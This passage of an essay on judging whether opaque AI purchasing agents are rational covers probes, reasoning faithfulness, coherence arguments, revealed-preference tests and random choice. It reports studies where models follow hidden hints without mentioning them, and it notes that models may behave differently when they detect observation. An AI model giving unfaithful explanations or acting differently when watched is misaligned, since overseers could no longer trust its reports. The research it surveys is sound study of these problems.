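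| It favours the row in which C appears | It will order from whichever supplier moves into that row, whatever its reasons |

The order is rational under the first explanation and irrational under the second. The third doesn't use beliefs or goals, and it is the better explanation if the agent keeps ordering from the same row when prices and delivery times change. Allouah and colleagues' shopping models fit the third explanation because their bias towards certain rows largely persisted when they were told to ignore position. A buyer who had chosen a row for a reason could have responded to that instruction.

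A non-rational explanation of one habit doesn't have to apply to everything the agent does. Its preference for a particular row may be a simple bias, while its understanding of a supplier's email is easier to explain by its beliefs.

### Looking inside and watching from outside

Researchers have used probes to look for beliefs in a model's internal activity. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something, such as whether a sentence is true, from the activity the sentence causes in the model. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, probes predicted the state of the board from Othello-GPT's activity with an error rate of 1.7%. The results for truth are less clear. Some probes trained on positive statements failed on negative ones, although later methods did better.

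Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current probes are too coarse to identify beliefs. A probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting something that usually accompanies it, such as whether experts widely believe a statement. It may also be unable to distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A production manager might draw up a schedule that assumes B will be on time while privately doubting it.

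Beliefs should depend on the evidence and not on the practical stakes, whereas acceptance can vary with the stakes. To test which attitude the agent has, an engineer could raise the cost of a stoppage from €5,000 to €500,000 while leaving the evidence about B unchanged. If the agent stops treating B as punctual in its delivery schedule, it probably only accepted, rather than believed, that B would be on time. The schedule is a better test than the order because the higher stakes would give the agent good reason to switch suppliers even if its beliefs stayed the same.

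Friedman and Duede therefore recommend starting with how a model behaves in many settings. Researchers can vary its training or standing instructions, the wording of requests, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see. Friedman and Duede compare this with research on electric fish, where scientists discovered how the fish filter certain signals only after watching them catch prey and learning which signals mattered.

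Internal evidence can still be useful despite their criticism. As they note, a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, and its behaviour alone may then be misleading. But before we can say that an internal state is the agent's belief about B, we need to know how that state affects the agent's choices as evidence, stakes and wording change.

### Does the process matter if nobody can audit it?

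Three hypothetical purchasing agents always order from B under normal conditions, when the quotes are sorted by expected total cost. One compares expected costs, another picks the top row, and the third picks B because its name is familiar. In one case, a software update sorts the quotes by price, which puts A first. In a separate case, the quotes are still sorted by expected total cost, but B's risk of late delivery rises from 5% to 50%. This raises B's expected cost to €13,300, so the software moves C to the top.

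| What the agent responds to | Normal conditions | Quotes sorted by price | B becomes unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | B | B | C |
| The top row | B | A | C |
| B's name | B | B | B |

After the update, the agent that picks the top row orders from A at an expected cost of €14,000, which is €2,950 more than B. When B becomes unreliable, the agent that responds to B's name spends €1,300 more than it would with C. The manufacturer could not have predicted either loss from the agents' earlier orders, because all three agents had perfect records.

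Some philosophers nevertheless think a good record is what matters. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works. Most people cannot explain how they recognise a friend's face, but they are justified in believing that the friend is there. On this view, a process can justify a belief without anyone auditing it, which is attractive when the system is too complex to audit.

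Others require a rational agent to have reasons for its beliefs. Laurence BonJour imagined a clairvoyant whose powers are perfectly reliable, but who has no evidence that he has them. If the clairvoyant suddenly believes that the president is in New York, BonJour thinks it is irrational for him to trust that belief. A definition that Rudolf Füchslin, an applied mathematician, takes from Günter Ropohl goes further by making the rationality of a process depend on whether people can interpret and communicate how it works. An opaque agent would therefore fail, however good its orders were.

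The table shows a well-known difficulty for reliabilism, which is that we have to specify a process before we can say how reliable it is. "Choosing the top row" is perfectly reliable when the software sorts by expected cost and unreliable when it sorts by price. An agent's record is evidence only about conditions like those the agent has already faced, and the manufacturer cannot tell which conditions are alike without some idea of what the agent responds to.

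Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a similar disagreement among AI researchers. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute uses the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Nobody knows exactly which statistical associations it uses, but they seem to work. But she also wants AI systems to reach the right answer for the right reason, so that people can trust them.

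If a mathematician can check a proof, it doesn't matter how the system found it. The manufacturer cannot check an order this way before the delivery arrives, so it has more reason to care how the agent chose. The manufacturer may still be rational to rely on the agent's record while conditions stay the same. But whether the manufacturer has good reasons to trust the agent is a separate question from whether the agent had good reasons to order from B.

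### Does written reasoning reveal the reasons?

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose the agent that picks the top row writes that it chose B because C was too expensive. The quotes support this, and it would be a good reason, but the agent chose B because it was in the top row, so its written reasoning is unfaithful.

In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to a question and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this work and reports that studies from 2023 and 2025 found models frequently following hints without mentioning them. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes the same effect when researchers reordered multiple-choice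 options. The models changed their answers but did not mention the order in their stated reasons.

In another kind of test, researchers alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how they cut it short, insert mistakes or rephrase it before the model answers. If the model gives the same answer after someone has inserted a serious mistake, the answer probably did not depend on that step. Quanta Magazine reports three results of this general kind:

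- In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested open reasoning models on mathematics questions. Between 30% and 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal causal impact on the answers, and removing half the steps barely reduced performance.
- Also in 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text. This did not reduce its performance on a formal reasoning task. Even when the researchers trained a model only on correct reasoning, it sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached a correct solution.
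- A 2024 study at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning.

The dots and the irrelevant text suggest that writing more tokens can help a model even if the words do not describe its calculation. However, a step that has little effect on the answer may still accurately describe part of the calculation. If a buyer adds up a bill twice, for example, removing the second calculation will not change the total. The hint tests are better evidence of unfaithfulness, because the hint changed the answer and the model's explanation left it out.

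Some evidence also favours written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites findings that it tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. That condition plausibly holds for a long multiplication, where later steps depend on earlier results, but less so for a choice among three suppliers that the model could make without writing anything. The review also cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing reasoning long after settling on an answer. *Lie to Me* describes an earlier test in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than comparable models without special training in reasoning. But that test used only one kind of hint, an answer suggested by the user, and one set of exam questions.

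Most of these experiments used older or smaller models, and researchers told Quanta Magazine that negative results for such models may not always apply to the newest ones. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw reasoning.

The manufacturer can still test the reasons its agent gives. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a method in which an evaluator finds the factor that the model called decisive, changes it in a new request, and checks whether the model behaves as its reasoning implied. The agent wrote that C was too expensive, so the engineer lowers C's price from €120 to €105 a box and keeps the rows in the same order. The whole order now costs €10,500 from C, which is always on time, compared with an expected €11,050 from B. An agent that had rejected C because of its price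 should switch to C, but the agent that picks the top row will order from B again.

*Position* suggests that developers could use such tests in training to make models' reasoning more faithful. An agent could then improve its score by changing either its orders or its explanations. An agent that kept ordering from the top row and said so would be reasoning faithfully, but it would still be a bad buyer.

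## Can any behaviour be called irrational?

An agent that always orders from the top row of a list is a bad buyer by the manufacturer's standards. But a defender could reply that the agent wants to order from the top row and always gets what it wants. If such a defence is always available, no behaviour is irrational, and we learn nothing about a system by calling it rational.

Rationalising a behaviour means finding a utility function, constraint or environment under which it is optimal. Some methods can do this for any behaviour, and most definitions of rationality allow at least one of them.

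### A utility function for every policy

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah popularised the simplest recipe, though others had noticed it before him. He was responding to the argument, described in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021), that advanced AI will be goal-directed because rational agents maximise expected utility. A goal-directed agent consistently does whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. Shah replied that every agent maximises some utility function, including agents that pursue no goal in this sense.

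Let the history $h$ be everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let $\pi(h)$ be the action its policy takes next. Then define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ earns 1 at every step, the most any policy can earn in a step. For example, a purchasing agent might order from C whenever an email contains the word "thanks" and from A otherwise. This utility function gives a point for exactly those orders.

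The function needs a small change if the agent's actions affect how long it keeps working. Suppose its policy is to close the purchasing account in March, which ends its work, so it earns 3 points, one for each month. A rival policy could keep the account open in March, lose that month's point, and then follow the original policy from April to December, earning 11 points. If the function instead awards nothing after the first departure from the original policy, the rival earns only 2.

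The recipe also covers an agent that samples its orders. We can count the state of its random number generator as part of the history, so that each history leads to a single order. A simpler option is to give every outcome the same utility, which makes every policy optimal.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't prevent us from calling any behaviour rational, because it leaves open what counts as an outcome. In the money pump, an agent pays 3 dollars for three swaps and ends up with the contract it started with. This seems irrational, but if the outcomes are whole histories, the agent may have wanted exactly those swaps. Grace compares the agent to someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where they began, with less money, but they wanted to see Paris.

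Shah argued that the theorem alone cannot show that advanced AI will pursue goals. Even a robot that only twitches on the floor maximises a utility function of this kind. He still thought people might well build advanced AI to pursue goals.

### The same orders, with opposite goals

Shah's recipe assumes that the agent succeeds completely. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine what happens if we also allow for failure. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. People make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer both their goals and how well they pursue them.

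Armstrong and Mindermann represent a goal as a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. A planner and a reward function fit the observed policy $\pi$ if

$$p(R)=\pi$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

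Here are three ways to interpret a purchasing agent that orders from B when B has the lowest expected cost.

| Planner | What it is supposed to want | Why it orders from B |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | Low costs | B has the lowest expected cost, €11,050 |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | High costs | It always picks the option that serves its goal worst |
| Indifferent: ignores rewards | Nothing | It would follow this policy whatever it wanted |

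The anti-rational interpretation fits any agent. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then $-p(-R)=p(R)=\pi$, because the two sign changes cancel. An agent that reliably saves money therefore behaves exactly like one that wants to waste money but plans as if it wanted to save it.

Most people would reject the anti-rational interpretation as absurd and choose the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Their argument runs as follows:

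1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit the policy can compute the policy by applying one to the other. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build the indifferent interpretation with a few extra instructions: always follow this policy, and set every reward to zero. Shah's utility function takes only a few more.
3. These interpretations are therefore almost as simple as any that fit.
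4. Reversing both signs also takes only a few instructions, so the anti-rational version of any interpretation is about as simple as the original.

A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible interpretation is a single character. The argument therefore applies only to languages that can express these basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that the interpretation people would accept is much more complex than the indifferent one. It would have to specify every human bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The sensible interpretation of an agent that always minimises cost may be very simple, but the corresponding anti-rational interpretation is just as simple.

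More observation would not help, since the observer in the argument already knows the whole policy. Yet people often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. Davidson's principle of charity is an assumption of this kind.

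The manufacturer can avoid part of the problem by judging its agent on cost, regardless of the agent's goals. It needs a further assumption only to claim that the agent has failed by its own standards.

### Constraints and environments chosen to fit

A definition that allows for an agent's limits gives a defender even more to adjust. An agent that always orders from A costs the manufacturer an average of €2,950 more per order than if it ordered from B. The defender could say that comparing quotes would cost this agent more than €2,950 in computation, so taking the first quote is the best program its machine can run. Or the defender could say that the habit suits a factory with more spare stock. A would be the cheapest supplier if ordering from it stopped the line less than 21% of the time, instead of 80%. Both explanations make the orders optimal, but neither has any support apart from the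 orders themselves.

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, make this charge against theories that describe the mind as a nearly optimal statistician. These theories use Bayes's rule, which says how to revise the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after seeing evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E)=\frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

$P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of $H$ before seeing the evidence. Bowers and Davis illustrate its importance with a patient who has a 0.5% chance of having cancer and tests positive. The test detects 99.5% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy people. By Bayes's rule, the patient now has a 33% chance of having cancer. If the prior chance had been one in three, the same result would have raised it to 98%.

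They cite a study in which 95 of 100 doctors ignored the prior and gave an answer close to the test's detection rate. In this example, that answer would be 99.5%. A theorist who wanted to call the doctors optimal could say that they started from a prior of two-thirds, since Bayes's rule then gives exactly 99.5%. This defence fails here because the example states the prior. But in many psychological experiments, nobody tells the participants what prior to use, so the theorist has to supply one, and may also have to supply a utility function and the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis.

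Bowers and Davis argue that theorists often make these choices after seeing the data. They suspect that different data would have led to a different Bayesian model but the same conclusion, that people are close to optimal. They add that researchers rarely compare these models with simpler ones, such as heuristics, which often predict much the same behaviour. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* uses a series of examples to argue that the selection of tasks matters as well as the selection of models, since people can look optimal if researchers concentrate on tasks that people do well.

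In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply that Bowers and Davis misdescribe why researchers build Bayesian models and how they use them. They also object that the criticism doesn't compare the Bayesian approach with specific alternatives. They argue that showing a solution is optimal lets researchers explain it by the purpose it serves. Bowers and Davis answer that researchers must assume near-optimality to begin such an analysis, and that in practice people also treat a good fit as evidence for optimality.

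As with resource-rational analysis, a good fit is weak evidence of optimality unless the researcher has fixed the assumptions independently. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, discuss a large collection of experiments in which people's perceptual judgements fell short of the optimum. They recommend focusing less on whether people are optimal and more on detailed models that explain their behaviour across many tasks. One commentator suggested that the effort of neural processing could explain such shortfalls if the standard for optimal behaviour took it into account. That may be true, but it explains little unless someone measures the effort separately.

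Armstrong and Mindermann think that resource rationality could in theory redefine many biases as the best use of limited computation in some ancestral environment. They regard this as extremely difficult in practice. They also reject the assumption it would require, that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

A constraint becomes informative when it has to explain more than one behaviour. Suppose the agent's other orders show that it requests an extra quote whenever it expects to save more than €50. Then comparing quotes cannot cost it anywhere near €2,950, and the defence of its orders from A fails.

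### A test that choices can fail

Economists can test whether any preferences, however unusual, would explain an agent's purchases, and some agents fail. The test uses an approach called revealed preference, which infers an agent's preferences from what it buys and what it could have bought instead. Suppose the purchasing agent has €10 a day to spend on packs of bolts and washers, and their prices change overnight.

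| | Price of bolts | Price of washers | What the agent buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €1 | €2 | 2 bolts, 4 washers | €10 | €8 |
| Tuesday | €2 | €1 | 4 bolts, 2 washers | €10 | €8 |

Write $(2,4)$ for two packs of bolts and four of washers, and assume only that the agent prefers more to less. On Monday, it could have bought $(4,2)$ and spent the remaining €2 on another pack of washers, making $(4,3)$. It chose $(2,4)$, so

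$$u(2,4)\ \ge\ u(4,3)\ >\ u(4,2)$$

On Tuesday, it could have bought $(2,4)$ and spent the remaining €2 on another pack of bolts, making $(3,4)$. It chose $(4,2)$, so

$$u(4,2)\ \ge\ u(3,4)\ >\ u(2,4)$$

The two results contradict each other, so no utility function that increases with the number of packs can fit both purchases. Even this test has to assume that more is better, because a function that gives every purchase the same utility would fit both. That is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, though a very weak one.

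The theorem that Andrews recommends for testing language models, which the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, extends this test to any finite record. Let $p_t$ be the prices on occasion $t$ and $x_t$ the goods the agent bought. Some increasing utility function fits the whole record if and only if we can find a number $U_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each occasion such that, for every pair of occasions $s$ and $t$,

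$$U_s \ \le\ U_t+\lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)$$

$U_t$ is the utility of what the agent bought on occasion $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is how much utility it attached to an extra euro on that occasion. The last term is the difference in cost between the two purchases at that occasion's prices. In the example, on each day the other day's purchase was €2 cheaper, so the conditions are $U_{\text{Tue}}\le U_{\text{Mon}}-2\lambda_{\text{Mon}}$ and $U_{\text{Mon}}\le U_{\text{Tue}}-2\lambda_{\text{Tue}}$. Both can hold only if each day's purchase has lower utility than the other's, which is impossible.

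Now suppose that the agent had bought two packs of bolts and six of washers on Tuesday. This would have cost €14 on Monday, so the agent could not have chosen it then, and the contradiction disappears. The values $U_{\text{Mon}}=0$, $U_{\text{Tue}}=3$ and $\lambda_{\text{Mon}}=\lambda_{\text{Tue}}=1$ meet the conditions. Afriat's method then constructs a utility function for $b$ packs of bolts and $w$ packs of washers:

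$$u(b,w)=\min\{\,b+2w-10,\ \ 2b+w-7\,\}$$

Monday's purchase has a utility of 0, the highest the agent could afford that day, because the first expression is at most 0 for anything that costs up to €10. Tuesday's purchase has a utility of 3, the highest available at Tuesday's prices. The agent need not have calculated these utilities, and other utility functions would fit its purchases just as well.

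Afriat also proposed measuring how badly a record fails by how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. In the original example they must shrink to 80%, as if the agent were wasting up to a fifth of its money.

### Would a random buyer pass?

An agent can pass this test without having any stable preferences. In 1987, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by the chance that a buyer who chooses at random will fail it. Passing a test with little power is weak evidence of consistency.

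Suppose a buyer spends the full €10 each day on a random mixture of bolts and washers, with every mixture equally likely and fractions of a pack allowed. The buyer contradicts itself only if it could have afforded each day's purchase on the other day. It could have afforded Monday's purchase on Tuesday if that purchase included at least 3⅓ packs of washers, which happens a third of the time. It could have afforded Tuesday's purchase on Monday a third of the time too. The random buyer therefore fails in one case out of nine and passes in the other eight.

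An engineer can increase the test's power by testing more purchases. If the engineer repeats the two-day test with 30 different pairs of products, the random buyer has only about a 3% chance of passing every time. The power also depends on the budgets. If prices had stayed the same and the budget had doubled on Tuesday, no buyer that spent all its money could have contradicted itself, because Tuesday's purchase would always have cost too much on Monday.

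An agent may pass a powerful test and still be a terrible buyer. For example, it could pass by always spending its whole budget on washers when the factory needed only bolts.

### Redescribing the options

We can call even the agent that bought $(2,4)$ and then $(4,2)$ rational if we treat "washers on Monday" and "washers on Tuesday" as different products. The agent then never turned down on one day what it chose on the other, so its purchases cannot conflict. Shah's utility function makes this distinction automatically, because it treats everything that follows a different history as a different outcome.

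Another way to redescribe the purchases is harder to dismiss. On both days, the agent bought four packs of the more expensive product and two of the cheaper one. If it treats a high price as a sign of quality, it made the same choice twice. We therefore need a way to tell which differences between options may count when we describe an agent's choices.

The philosopher John Broome proposed that we distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But when he has to choose between staying at home and climbing, he climbs, so his preferences seem to form a cycle. Maurice explains that staying at home would be cowardly if the alternative were climbing, but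 not if it were Rome. If it is rational to care about cowardice, staying at home is a different outcome in each case, and there is no cycle.

By Broome's rule, the day of the week cannot justify the purchasing agent's choices, because identical washers are equally useful on Monday and Tuesday. Quality might justify them, if the price really is evidence of it. The rule requires a judgement about what it is rational to care about, which consistency alone cannot supply. Broome accepted this, and argued that anyone who wants the axioms to forbid something must also accept that rationality sometimes requires indifference. This is awkward for people whose reason for liking coherence is that it lets an agent want anything at all.

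The economist Amartya Sen doubted that choices can be consistent or inconsistent on their own. In one of his examples, a guest takes nothing when only one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. This violates a standard condition, under which adding an option should not reverse a choice between the others. But the guest has a good reason, since taking the last apple would be greedy. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing their aims, values or norms.

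Broome keeps the axioms and restricts how we may describe the outcomes, whereas Sen denies that the axioms can show a choice to be irrational unless we assume something about the agent's aims. The manufacturer can follow either of them by listing the features that matter to it, such as quantity, quality, price and delivery date, and treating two purchases as the same if they match on every feature. A defender may still argue for another feature, but has to explain why a buyer of bearings should care about it.

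### Restricting the utility function

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) considers whether restricting what counts as an outcome could save the original argument from Shah's objection. Ngo distinguishes world-states, which are snapshots of the universe at one moment, from world-trajectories, which are the universe's whole course from beginning to end. If agents may have preferences over trajectories, Shah is right that no behaviour is incoherent. If they may have preferences only over states, an agent that pays to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley and back to San Francisco looks incoherent, because it could have stayed where it was.

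But this limit excludes many sensible goals. Ngo gives the example of writing a book that someone will read every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world is enough to show whether the author has succeeded. Similarly, a manufacturer may want its agent to order from each supplier at least once a year, and success depends on the orders placed over the whole year.

The limit also doesn't make circular travel irrational, because the traveller never returns to exactly the same state. They are at least slightly older and remember the journey. We ignore such details when someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, but no theorem requires an agent to ignore them. We could therefore call circular travel irrational only by grouping states according to the features people consider important, and the theorems don't identify those features. Ngo broadly agrees with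 Shah and would give up formal coherence as a way to predict behaviour. In a later note on the post, Ngo withdraws his confidence in the two definitions but not in the post's main point.

Someone defending an agent's behaviour as rational can also appeal to the agent's uncertainty. An agent that orders from a supplier with a terrible record may believe that the supplier is about to improve. For any finite series of orders, some strange set of initial beliefs would make every order sensible.

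Such limits can still be reasonable if something other than the theorems supports them. Developers often train a system by scoring the results it achieves. If they score a purchasing agent by what the factory receives and pays, they have good reason to expect its preferences to concern parts and money, not the exact sequence of its swaps. This expectation is based on how the system is trained, and it could turn out to be wrong.

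### Behaviour together with what produces it

Grace accepts that any sequence of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, but she doesn't think it follows that coherence has no effect on what agents do. A consideration can make some behaviours more likely and others less so without ruling any out. She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent preferences that fit its behaviour.

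In her example, Assistant-Bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at first, and cannot go to the morning classes. Some utility function ranks this sequence of choices above all others. But if Assistant-Bot wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these two goals differently from one offer to the next, it has wasted money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

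Grace compares this with two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, and the other cannot agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but an observer who knew what was happening inside would expect the second to drive off once the couple agreed.

Grace's reply makes irrationality depend on how an agent's behaviour fits what is going on inside it. To judge an opaque model, someone would have to find out what its preferences are. The tests that vary prices, evidence, stakes and row order can help, but their results can be interpreted in more than one way. Grace acknowledges that it isn't always obvious what inside an agent counts as a preference, and that coherence arguments may not apply to something that has none.

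Grace does not claim that the pressure towards coherence is strong. According to AI Impacts, an agent could correct itself only if it detected the inconsistency, stood to lose enough to care about it, wanted to remove it, and could change its own preferences. A purchasing agent with fixed weights cannot change its own preferences, though its developers could change the weights. Grace notes that people remain incoherent in well-known experiments despite having had hundreds of thousands of years to improve.

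### Simplicity and new predictions

Another reply to Shah is that we should treat a system as a maximiser only if doing so helps us describe or predict it. For the twitching robot, "it twitches" predicts everything that Shah's utility function does, in far fewer words. Nobody can write down the utility function without first knowing how the robot will twitch.

The same comparison can show that a purchasing agent does follow a pattern. Suppose it has answered 1,000 requests, each with an order from one of three suppliers. Listing the orders takes about 1,585 bits. If the rule "order where the expected cost is lowest" predicts 950 of them, listing the 50 exceptions takes about 330 bits, so the rule gives a shorter description if it can be written in less than about 1,250 bits. Unlike the list, the rule also predicts what the agent will do when prices change, and it identifies 50 orders that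 may be mistakes.

Critics object that this makes goals depend on what the observer knows. Many people, for example, have no better way to predict their laptop than to imagine that it wants something. Comparing the shortest possible descriptions, rather than the ones a particular person knows, can reduce the problem, although the shortest ones are much harder to find.

Simplicity and prediction are good reasons to prefer the cost rule to a list of everything the agent does. But they cannot resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because an agent that wants low costs would place the same orders next month as one that wants high costs but always fails to get them. They also cannot show that the 50 exceptions were mistakes. The agent may have had a good reason for each one, such as a warning about a supplier, which the rule doesn't take into account.

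### What to fix in advance

Each definition can yield a verdict of irrationality if someone settles certain questions before judging the agent's choices.

| Definition | What someone must fix first | A choice that would then be irrational |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Which options count as the same, and some limit on the utility function, such as that more is better | Buying $(2,4)$ on Monday and $(4,2)$ on Tuesday |
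| Success by a stated measure | The measure, the period it covers and the evidence that counts | Ordering from A when stoppages count as a cost |
| Satisficing | The aspiration level, and when the agent may change it | Turning down a quote that scores 85 when the level is 80 |
| Bounded optimality | The machine, its available programs, the price of computation and the likely environments | Running a program when the same machine could run one with a higher expected score |
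| Ecological rationality | The environment and what counts as success in it | Ordering from the top row when the list is in order of price |
| Relation among beliefs, goals and reasons | Evidence of the agent's beliefs and goals apart from the choice in question | Ordering from C while wanting the lowest cost and believing that B offers it |

Whoever decides these things may get them wrong. The manufacturer might decide that identical packs count as the same product, see the agent fail the two-day test, and only then consider that the agent may be treating price as a sign of quality. The manufacturer can still test this explanation on new purchases. If it is right, the agent should stop favouring the more expensive packs when a certificate shows that quality doesn't vary with price. If the agent still buys four of the more expensive packs and two of the cheaper ones, the manufacturer can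 reject the explanation and keep its original verdict.

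## Telling randomness from inconsistency

Given the same request each time, the purchasing agent orders from A in about 60 of 100 runs, from B in 30 and from C in 10. It seems to prefer A to B on one run and B to A on another. That may be inconsistency, but rational agents sometimes have good reason to choose at random, and even unplanned variation can come from several rankings that are each consistent. An engineer can often tell these cases apart by counting the agent's choices over many runs.

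### When is it rational to choose at random?

If an agent picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that option has an expected utility of $u_i$, the agent's overall expected utility is

$$\sum_i p_i u_i$$

This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the highest $u_i$. It equals the highest only if all the options the agent might pick tie for first place. Random choice is therefore harmless when the agent is indifferent, and otherwise gives a lower average than always picking the best option. By the manufacturer's measure, the suppliers don't tie, and the agent's split costs €1,865 more per order than always buying from B.

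The agent might still be indifferent by its own preferences. If so, a discount of €1 a box from A would make it order from A on every run.

The argument about averages assumes that nobody else reacts to the agent's policy. Suppose the agent can inspect B's deliveries for €100 each. A poor batch earns B €200 and costs the manufacturer €500 if it gets through, but costs B €600 if an inspection catches it. If B can predict which deliveries the agent will inspect, it will send a poor batch whenever it expects no inspection, so the best predictable policy is to inspect every delivery, at €100 each.

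Now suppose the agent inspects each delivery with 30% probability. If B cheats, it loses €40 on average, because 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 600 = −40. B does better by being honest, and inspections cost the manufacturer an average of only €30 per delivery. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Inspecting three deliveries in every ten on a fixed schedule would not work, because B could cheat on the other seven.

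Exploration can also justify varied choices. Suppose a new supplier, D, has a 20% chance of charging €10,000 for every order and an 80% chance of charging €12,000. On average, a first order from D costs €550 more than one from B. If D charges €10,000, the manufacturer saves €1,050 on each later order, so the expected saving from trying D is €210 per later order. Trying D is worthwhile if the manufacturer will place at least three more orders after the first.

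But a trial is useful only if someone keeps the result. A model with fixed weights that handles each order in a fresh session learns nothing from trying D, so its variation cannot be exploration. An agent can also explore without chance, by trying D first and then deciding. Chance is more useful when many factories run the same model, since a fixed rule might send all their trial orders to D on the same day.

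### Utilities that vary

Psychologists and economists often describe variable choices with a random-utility model. On each occasion, every option has a utility drawn at random, and the chooser takes the option with the highest one. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a version in 1927 in which the utilities follow bell curves. If the utilities of $x$ and $y$ are independent, with averages $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

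$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 70, 60 and 50 for the agent, each with a standard deviation of 10. The agent then chooses A over B 76% of the time, B over C 76% of the time, and A over C 92% of the time. The agent has one underlying ranking, with A first, B second and C third, and its departures from that ranking are noise.

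In Duncan Luce's model, each option has a fixed positive weight $v$, and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total weight:

$$P(i)=\frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

Under Luce's rule, weights of 6, 3 and 1 give the purchasing agent's 60%, 30% and 10%. An option's weight must stay the same when the other options change, so an agent offered only A and B should choose A in 67% of runs. Statisticians call this two-option case the Bradley–Terry model. The softmax function has the same form as Luce's rule, but a language model calculates new scores for every prompt, so nothing guarantees that it will keep the 2:1 ratio between A and B.

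Ordinary transitivity applies to fixed preferences, so an agent whose choices vary needs a probabilistic version. Two common versions apply when an agent chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over C, whichever is more frequent.

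Thurstone's model always satisfies the weak condition, because the agent more often chooses the option with the higher average utility, but it can violate the strong one. If the agent knows little about C, the standard deviation of C's utility might be 30 instead of 10. The agent then chooses A over C only 74% of the time, less often than it chooses A over B, although it still has a single underlying ranking. The strong condition always holds if the noise has the same distribution for every option.

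### Three consistent rankings that make a cycle

Suppose the agent uses three rankings, each on a third of its runs. The first is A, B, C, the second is B, C, A, and the third is C, A, B. A comes above B in the first and third rankings, so the agent chooses A over B two times in three. It chooses B over C, and C over A, just as often. Its majority choices therefore form a cycle, although none of its rankings contains one. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in 1785, and it explains how majority votes on the company boards that Bales discusses can form a cycle.

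A broker could not rely on the money pump against this agent. The pump works only if the agent accepts three particular swaps, and the agent will refuse at least one of them whichever ranking it uses on a given run. But if the agent draws a new ranking for every offer, it will sometimes accept all three.

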